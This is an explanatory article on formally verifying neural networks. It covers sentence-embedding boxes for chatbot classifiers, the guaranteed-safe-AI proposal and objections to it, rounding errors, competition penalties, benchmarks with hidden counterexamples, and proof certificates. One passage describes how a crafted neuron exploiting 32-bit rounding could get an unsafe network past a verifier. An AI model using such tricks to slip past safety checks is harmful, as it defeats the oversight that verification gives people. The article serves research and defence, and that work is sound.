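Some of the 662 violations must involve real sentences, since a box is violated whenever the classifier mislabels the sentence it was drawn around. But similar networks that Casadio and colleagues trained misclassified only 4% to 7% of their training sentences. If the competition's networks are about as accurate on positive sentences, these errors explain only a small part of the 61% of boxes with violations. The rest involve either mislabelled variants or points that may not correspond to any sentence, and the competition results don't distinguish between the two.

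Proofs have the opposite problem. In the example, another wording might have the vector (3, 5), which also scores −0.5. The classifier gets this wording wrong, but a proof about the box would not reveal the error because the vector is outside the box. The developer can run the classifier on a sentence someone has already typed, so a proof is most useful for sentences nobody has tried. But nobody knows in advance which of those will fall inside a proved box.

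A box can also contain sentences that belong to the other class. Casadio and colleagues asked the chatbot Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the listener is human. If its vector lies in a proved box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will get this sentence wrong.

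All of this depends on Sentence-BERT, which is far larger than the classifier and which the verifier doesn't check. The proof starts from the vectors Sentence-BERT produces, so it holds even if a dangerous question and a harmless one get nearly the same vector.

### How many rewordings the boxes contain

Casadio and colleagues measured how often new rewordings fall inside the boxes. They generated 144,500 variants of the chatbot questions and 11,209 of the medical ones, then counted how many had vectors inside at least one box. They call this share generalisability. The table compares it with the share of boxes that ERAN, a verifier based on bounds, could prove for a network with ordinary training:

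| Topic | Boxes | Boxes proved | New rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | each number ±0.005 around a sentence | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Chatbot | each number ±0.05 around a sentence | 0% | 38.47% |
| Chatbot | around word-level variants | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Chatbot | one box for all sentences | 0% | 50.91% |
| Medical | each number ±0.005 around a sentence | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical | each number ±0.05 around a sentence | 5.00% | 28.49% |
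| Medical | around rephrased sentences | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| Medical | one box for all sentences | 0% | 37.13% |

The smallest boxes are easy to prove but nearly useless. On the medical questions, ERAN proved 98% of them, but they contained only 10 of the 11,209 rewordings. Reporting only the share of proved boxes would make this look like the best result in the table.

The last column counts all boxes, whether or not the verifier proved them. This is clear from the second row, where ERAN proved nothing but the boxes still contain 38% of the rewordings. The share of rewordings covered by a proof is therefore lower than these figures, and the table doesn't show by how much.

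The test rewordings are also fairly mild. For the chatbot questions, six of the eleven kinds of change in the test set also produced the word-level boxes, and the other five are typing errors. None is a real paraphrase such as "Am I speaking with a person?" A question phrased in an unexpected way could easily fall outside every box.

Still, the word-level boxes contain almost half of the rewordings while filling less than 10⁻²² percent of the region that encloses the whole dataset. The vectors of similar sentences evidently cluster tightly, as the method requires. This result also supports the suspicion that most violating points are far from any sentence.

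### Better boxes and better training

*ANTONIO* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the pipeline, reports that verifiers failed to prove anything useful about boxes drawn naively around sentences. One remedy is to rotate the vectors first, so that their directions of greatest variation line up with the sides of the box. In the two-number example, the new coordinates could be x₁ + x₂ and x₂ − x₁. The second is 0 for all three wordings, so the box shrinks to a line on which the score is always 1.5, and the property holds.

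Casadio and colleagues rotated all their boxes. On one medical network, they also replaced the boxes with zonotopes, which can fit the variants more closely, and the share of regions that the verifier CORA could prove rose from 29% to 56%.

They also tried different kinds of training. These are the shares of boxes that Marabou proved, with the same boxes in each column:

| Training | Chatbot, word-level boxes | Medical, rephrasing boxes |
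|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.69% | 61.57% |
| Variants added to the training data | 11.30% | 38.22% |
| Attacks within ±0.05 of each sentence | 41.93% | 66.22% |
| Attacks within the boxes themselves | 45.12% | 82.24% |

Adding variants to the training data didn't help, probably because extra examples constrain the network only at individual points, while an attack searches a whole region. Casadio and colleagues conclude that using the sentences' meaning to shape the boxes matters most in training. The table supports this for the medical rephrasings, but for the chatbot questions, training with any kind of attack produced most of the gain.

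The choice of verifier matters as well. On the medical network in the last row, α,β-CROWN proved 88% of the boxes. (The paper's text claims that Marabou proves more than α,β-CROWN, but its own comparison shows the opposite.)

Training makes more boxes provable but doesn't move them, so they contain no more sentences than before. Larger boxes would contain more, but they soon become impossible to prove. Some boxes may also include questions that should have a different label, because Polyjuice, the program that rephrased the medical questions, generates counterfactuals, which can change a sentence's meaning.

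### Properties that nobody can write down

How well engineers can define a property's input set X and its set of acceptable outputs Y varies a great deal:

| Question | Inputs X | Acceptable outputs Y |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | ranges of distance, angle and speed | a condition on the advice |
| Image classification | small changes to one picture | the label a person gave it |
| Recognising a question | a box around sample wordings | the label a person gave it |
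| Giving medical advice | every possible conversation | harmless answers |

In the first row, both sets come from an understanding of the problem. In the second, the property requires only that small changes to a picture don't change the answer, and a person has to supply the right answer for each picture. The third row also relies on software to identify which sentences mean the same thing. The last row has no agreed formula for Y.

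Casadio and colleagues give an example of a question where advice could do harm: "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?" The right answer depends on which painkillers the user means, how many they have taken and whether they have liver disease. The sentence doesn't contain this information, so even a perfect description of its meaning would not determine which answers are harmless.

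Developers can specify narrower properties, for example that an answer never contains a certain phrase. But a ban on "take ten tablets" would still allow "finish the packet".

Another option is to train a second network to judge answers and use its verdict as the specification. VNN-LIB 2.0 could in principle express this, because it allows properties that involve several networks. But the definition of "harmless" would then be implicit in the judge's weights, and a proof would show only that the judge approves every answer, including any harmful ones it approves by mistake.

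### The proposal for guaranteed safety

Some researchers nevertheless want formal guarantees for advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced from three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
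- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be absolute or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model can leave things out, but it should include all future effects that matter for the specification and be conservative where feasible.

Such a specification covers the consequences of a network's output, whereas most of the competition's properties cover only the output itself. For the painkiller question, the world model would include the possible drugs, doses and illnesses, and the specification would limit the risk to the patient. The verified controllers for cars and aircraft already work this way, with equations of motion as the world model and "no collision" as the specification.

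The best argument for the proposal is that testing is least reliable in the most dangerous cases. A capable system will meet situations that nobody tested, and people will deliberately look for inputs that make it fail. A proof covers every case in the model, including those that nobody thought of. A numerical limit on risk also gives regulators something to enforce. The talk *Provably Safe AI* argues that general AI without such a limit should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without one.

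### Disagreements about the verifier

One objection is that verifiers cannot handle networks of the necessary size. The evidence so far supports this, since attempts to verify language models have been limited to small models, small changes or isolated parts of a model.

Supporters reply that the proof doesn't have to be about the large network. *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated method that extracted a Python program for addition from a small network trained to add numbers. The researchers then used Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Developers could use the program instead of the network. However, the speaker calls this a toy example, and everyone agrees on what addition is. Extracting a program that gives medical advice would be much harder, and there would still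 be no definition of a correct answer to check it against.

A related approach is to leave the network unverified and have a simple program check each action it proposes, blocking any that falls outside a list of safe limits. The proof then only has to cover the limits and the checking program, whatever the size of the network. This works well when the action is an acceleration, but to check a paragraph of advice, the program needs the same missing definition.

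Supporters also expect AI to greatly reduce the work that formal methods require, so they don't regard slow adoption so far as decisive. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, is some evidence for this, since Ladner and colleagues report that its developers built it with an AI coding tool in only two months. Building a verifier that quickly is impressive, but it doesn't help with choosing which properties to prove.

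The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* raises a different objection, about incentives. The speaker broadly favours using AI to write formally verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. If developers were expected to build such software instead of generally capable AI, the approach would be uncompetitive, even with a perfect verifier.

### Disagreements about the specification and the world model

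On safeNLP, the two best tools settle every instance within 20 seconds, but doubts remain about what their answers mean. The most serious objections to guaranteed safety are of this kind, because they would remain even if a verifier could answer any precisely stated question immediately.

Critics argue that biology and most other real-world processes have no complete set of rules to derive a proof from, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. *Formal Verification is Overrated* discusses a proposal that would depend on predicting biological effects, and compares what the proposal would require to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The speaker notes that even the function of much human RNA is unknown.

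*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* partly anticipates this by allowing models that are incomplete but cautious. But a cautious model for a medical chatbot would have to allow for every allergy a patient might have. Almost any drug would then harm someone in the model, so recommending nothing may be the only behaviour the verifier can prove safe. Loose bounds on neurons cause the same kind of failure. More computation can often tighten those bounds, but it can't supply the missing information about the patient.

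The other reply is to accept a small probability of harm. Suppose the verifier proves that this probability is at most ε as long as the world behaves as the model allows, and let δ be the probability that it doesn't. Then

probability of harm ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the guaranteed limit is slightly above 1%, and even a perfect verifier could not bring it below 1%. The proposal allows several world models at once, which can reduce δ only if at least one covers what actually happens.

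People also make mistakes when writing specifications, even in simple settings. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer found the mismatch in their single-lane driving study because they could compare the specification with a simulator. There is no such reference for "harmless advice", and people disagree about what the words should mean.

These objections don't rule out useful guarantees where the surroundings are simple and the requirements are clear, as with a car's braking distance. For a general-purpose chatbot, the objections are stronger than the replies, because neither faster verifiers nor AI-written proofs would reduce δ. The comparison with drugs also supports the objections, because although regulators require limits on a drug's risks, the evidence for those limits comes mainly from trials on patients.

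## Whether a verifier's answer can be trusted

A user can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, regardless of how the verifier found it or whether the verifier's code has bugs. An answer that the property holds covers infinitely many inputs, so no number of runs can confirm it. Unless the verifier also supplies a proof that someone else can check, the user has to trust the answer.

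Even when the theory behind a method is correct, its answers can be wrong for two reasons: computers round numbers, and programs have bugs.

### When rounding changes the answer

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but the deployed network usually computes with 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. The computer rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations.

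Above 16,777,216, the 32-bit format has no odd numbers. Suppose a neuron r adds up 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216. The exact sum is 1. A computer that adds from left to right rounds the first result back to 16,777,216 and ends up with 0, while one that cancels the two large numbers first gets 1. Now add this neuron to the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/2), whose output must not exceed 0.6:

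h(x) = f(x) + 0.2 · (1 − r).

| Arithmetic | r | Largest output | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 0.5 | holds |
| 32-bit, left to right | 0 | 0.7 | violated |
| 32-bit, large numbers first | 1 | 0.5 | holds |

A verifier that uses exact arithmetic can answer "holds" for a property that is true of the network as a mathematical function but false of the program on some computers. Training is unlikely to produce a neuron that causes this error by accident, but someone who wants to get a bad network past a verifier could add one. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* warns that rounding differences can invalidate many of the proofs that current verifiers produce, and that the usual file formats for networks leave out the implementation details needed to rule this out.

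The verifier also rounds in its own calculations. A careful verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so its rounding errors can only loosen the bounds. But in the example, the bounds still depend on the order of addition. If the verifier adds from left to right, it calculates that r lies between 0 and 2, which covers both computers' results. If it cancels the large numbers first, it calculates that r is exactly 1, which excludes the 0 that the other computer produces. The verifier therefore has to be given the order in which the deployed program adds.

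Among the 2026 entrants, PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness, but only for calculations on the CPU. PyRAT can also use a GPU, and the machine it ran on in 2026 had one.

Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. Their program regularly put its current values back into the original equations to measure the accumulated error. If the error was too large, the program rebuilt its equations from the original ones in as few pivots as possible. They wrote that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness. The same caveat applies to their proofs about the ACAS Xu networks.

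### Activation functions in 32-bit arithmetic

Rounding can affect even a single activation function. SoftSign(x) = x/(1 + |x|) is an S-shaped function that takes less computation than a sigmoid. In exact arithmetic it never decreases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does:

- At x = 15, the computer calculates 15/16 = 0.9375.
- At x ≈ 15.0000029, three representable numbers later, 1 + x falls halfway between two representable numbers and the computer rounds it up. The denominator is now slightly too large, and the result is about 0.93749994.

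The 2025 study that gives this example also tested 57 stated properties of activation functions by brute force, which is feasible because there are only about 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers. Of these properties, 44 held and 13 had a counterexample. Some of the 13 may also be false in exact arithmetic, so rounding may not explain every failure.

Tools for verifying ordinary C programs do reason about rounding, and they can be run on a network's code. The study tried eight of them on 912 programs, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong.

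For now, the practical remedy is to prove a slightly stricter limit than necessary, as with near ties in sigmoid networks. The margin covers ordinary rounding errors, but not those in a network like h, where rounding changes the output by 0.2.

### What counts as a counterexample

Rounding also complicates checking a counterexample, because a verifier and the organisers' reference program may calculate slightly different outputs for the same input. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP therefore accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the property being checked. The property that f never exceeds 1/2 holds, because 1/2 is the true maximum, but with any tolerance on the output, x = 0.7 counts as a violation. The rules could therefore accept a proof of the property from one tool and a counterexample to it from another.

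A tolerance on the input can do more harm. Adding 10,000 · ReLU(x − 1) to the running example doesn't change its output for x between −1 and 1. But if a counterexample may lie up to 0.0001 outside the region, x = 1.0001 counts as one, because the output there is about 1.5.

The 2026 rules work as follows:

1. The input must lie in the region exactly.
2. The organisers run the network on this input themselves, with a fixed version of the software.
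3. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and counts as evidence against any tool that answered "holds".
4. If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used against other tools.

A tool can therefore no longer lose points for a correct proof because of another tool's near miss. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run uses rounded arithmetic, so the verdict in very close cases may still depend on numerical details. Using a fixed software version makes these verdicts reproducible, but doesn't guarantee that they hold on every computer.

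### The penalties of 2026

Eight of the thirteen tools in the regular track received penalties:

| Tool | Penalised answers | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three others |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
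| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These numbers include "violated" answers with a missing or invalid counterexample, so they are not counts of false proofs. For example, a late bug invalidated Agate's counterexamples. On safeNLP, Agate received 661 penalties and the best tools found 662 violations, so most of Agate's penalised answers were probably correct but had unusable counterexamples.

NeuralSAT's 86 penalties on the same benchmark are harder to interpret, because the published totals fit two explanations with very different consequences for a user. NeuralSAT found valid counterexamples for 573 violated instances and received no credit for the other 89. The 86 penalties could come from a fault in how it reports counterexamples, or they could be false proofs.

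### False proofs that no one can refute

A tool that falsely reports "holds" is penalized only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The scoring therefore gives the least protection against false proofs on the hardest instances, where a proof from a single tool would be most impressive.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 the Marabou team claimed proofs for every instance of the vision transformer benchmark. No participant could find a violation on that benchmark. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. ACT's claim to have settled the entire benchmark in 2026 is equally hard to check.

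Zhou and colleagues wanted test questions to which they already knew the answer, so they trained networks with counterexamples hidden inside them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose random inputs with random labels. Around half of them, choose a nearby point to serve as the counterexample, close to a corner of the allowed region.
2. Train the network to give the wrong label at the chosen point, but only barely. Once the wrong class leads by 0.01, the training stops pushing, because a larger lead would make the point easier to find.
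3. At the same time, attack the network and train it to give the right label at every point the attacks try. Fixing one weak spot tends to reopen earlier ones, so the training also reuses the attacks from the last 300 rounds.
4. Run much stronger attacks on the finished network and drop any counterexample whose region these attacks manage to break.

The other half of the inputs have no planted counterexample, so a developer can't assume that every property is false. The 26 small networks contain 206 hidden counterexamples. On two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from correctly classified inputs.

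Any proof for one of these 206 properties must be false. The networks used ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, and a few contained attention or average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of a picture with its mean. Three of the four verifiers produced false proofs:

| Verifier | Kind of network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input region | average pooling | 7 of 20 |
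| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the input region | average pooling | 4 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh | 10 of 18 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | vision transformer | 19 of 20 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same bug because both used a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. The library assumed that neighbouring windows in average pooling never overlap and have no gaps between them. If a network broke this assumption, the library silently calculated bounds for a different network. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The cause of Marabou's false proofs remains unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

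Comparing the two tools would not have revealed the bug, because they gave the same wrong answer on many of these questions. SuperSimple, the baseline in the 2026 competition, also uses auto_LiRPA, so its agreement with α,β-CROWN is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent programs.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but neither could handle the vision transformers. A tool can also pass this kind of test by proving very little. PyRAT found none of the planted counterexamples, and on the simplest convolutional networks it proved only 25% of the properties without one, compared with 45% for α,β-CROWN when splitting on neurons.

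### Other ways to catch a false proof

The 2026 competition included a new version of SoundnessBench with 60 instances on two ReLU networks. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, found 45 violations, proved 14 properties, and received a penalty on the remaining instance. Four other tools also proved 14. The best tools can now find most of these hidden counterexamples, at least on ReLU networks. But the benchmark no longer tests sigmoid, tanh or attention, where Marabou's false proofs occurred.

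The organisers say they will explore using known answers as the ground truth in future competitions. A false proof could then lose points even if no tool finds a counterexample.

More such benchmarks are becoming available. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes a way to construct questions whose answers can be calculated by hand. This method exposed another bug in a popular verifier and several problems with numerical tolerances.

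Developers can also look for bugs without knowing the correct answers. ACT's search engine runs the network on sample inputs and compares every result with the bounds it has calculated. If a neuron outputs 0.7 and its upper bound is 0.6, the bound is wrong, even if the property being verified is true. This check could have exposed the average-pooling bug on an ordinary network without hidden counterexamples. ACT still received penalties, which suggests that the check can't detect every error.

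### Vibecheck and code written by an AI

Vibecheck finished second in 2026 with no penalised answers. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, call it "vibe-coded", a term for software made by instructing an AI model instead of writing the code. They used the coding tool Claude Code for two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8.

This is a strong result for a new program. nnenum, an older verifier from the same group, received 58 penalties. On ten benchmarks, Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN both settled every instance and reported the same number of proofs. Those benchmarks account for 965 of Vibecheck's 1,947 proofs, so a second tool probably supports about half of its proofs.

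The absence of penalties is weaker evidence than it seems. Verifiers usually search for a counterexample first, so an easy violation never tests the part of the program that produces proofs. The informative cases are those where Vibecheck found no counterexample but another tool did. Comparing its results with α,β-CROWN's gives at least 22 of these:

- 14 on the traffic-sign networks
- 6 on SoundnessBench
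- 2 on a benchmark of malware detectors.

Vibecheck seems to have left all 22 cases open, which was correct. But it proved nothing on the traffic-sign networks, so only the other eight cases are much help in judging its proofs. If Vibecheck wrongly proved one in five properties of this kind, it would still have about a one-in-six chance of making no errors on eight of them.

Agreement with α,β-CROWN is also limited evidence that Vibecheck is correct. Coding models learn from public code, which probably includes α,β-CROWN, so Vibecheck may share its mistakes. Vibecheck's 111 proofs for vision transformers are for a benchmark on which no tool found any violation.

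The record also can't show how well an AI would have done without expert guidance. Bak created nnenum and helps organise the competition, so he knew which methods to ask for and how to test them.

None of this makes Vibecheck less trustworthy than its competitors. Human programmers introduced the average-pooling bug, which went unnoticed in the leading verifier. Users of any of these tools need a way to check a proof without relying on who wrote the verifier.

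### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier can record why a property holds in a proof certificate, which a much smaller program can then check. Branch and bound already produces most of the certificate's contents, because the verifier has found a bound that rules out a violation for each final case (a leaf of the search tree).

In the running example, let U = ReLU(x) and W = ReLU(x − 1/2). A violation would need U − W > 0.6. After a split at x = 0, the certificate could consist of these two leaves:

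| Leaf | Inequalities | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | U ≤ 0 and W ≥ 0 | U − W ≤ 0 |
| x ≥ 0 | U ≤ x and W ≥ x − 1/2 | U − W ≤ 1/2 |

Both consequences contradict U − W > 0.6, so the property holds.

In general, the verifier has to multiply the inequalities by suitable non-negative numbers before adding them. With a limit of 0.8 instead of 0.6, no split is necessary. The certificate uses U ≤ (x + 1)/2 with multiplier 1, and W ≥ x − 1/2 and W ≥ 0 with multiplier 1/2 each. When these are added, x cancels and U − W ≤ 0.75 remains. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

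The α and β values that α,β-CROWN tunes play the same role. For example, the multiplier of 1/2 for W ≥ x − 1/2 is the α = 1/2 that gave the best bound in the section on image classifiers. A verifier of this kind therefore already computes these numbers and only needs to save them.

The checker then does three things:

1. It confirms that every split has both of its branches, so that the leaves cover all inputs.
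2. It confirms that each inequality follows from the network, the input region or the assumptions of that leaf. An inequality such as U ≤ (x + 1)/2 relies on x lying between −1 and 1. If such a range comes from an earlier calculation, that calculation needs its own certificate.
3. It multiplies and adds the inequalities, and confirms that the result contradicts a violation.

The checker doesn't search, so it can be short, and it can use exact fractions even when the verifier can't. A certificate can tolerate small errors in its multipliers. If rounding turned the two halves into 0.4999 and 0.5001, x would no longer cancel completely, leaving U − W ≤ 0.0001x + 0.74995. Since x is at most 1, the bound would be 0.75005, still well below 0.8. If rounding during the search produces a false certificate, the checker rejects it.

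To check a proof about a ReLU network, a checker needs only addition, multiplication and comparison. For a sigmoid network, it also has to confirm that each tangent or chord stays on the correct side of the curve, which requires guaranteed bounds on the exponential function.

### What certificates cost and what they leave out

The main drawback is the size of the certificate, which grows with the number of leaves. Reluplex needed 548,496 splits for property 6 of the ACAS Xu networks, which produces about the same number of leaves. With a thousand eight-byte multipliers per leaf, the certificate would take about 4.4 gigabytes, not counting the certificates for tightened bounds. Verifiers that need fewer splits would produce smaller certificates.

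Some certificates probably have to be long. Deciding whether a ReLU network violates a property is NP-complete, so if every true property had a short proof, every NP problem would also have short proofs for its "no" answers, which most experts doubt.

A certificate proves a statement only about exact arithmetic, so the network h would pass. The checker must also read the network correctly. A checker that used the same faulty library to interpret average pooling would approve the same false proofs. To catch that bug, it would have to derive the inequalities from the network file with its own code.

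Ladner and colleagues cite three papers as signs of growing research on proofs of verifiers' answers. In 2022, Omri Isac, Guy Katz and two colleagues added proof production to Marabou and reported that producing proofs took little extra time on the ACAS Xu networks. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), whose authors include developers of Marabou and CORA, extends proof production to methods that verify a simplified network in place of the original. The NeuralSAT team published *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* in 2026.

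Zhou and colleagues point out that the 2022 approach's proofs work only for the verifier it was built into. In 2026 the competition did not require certificates for "holds" answers, but the organisers describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.
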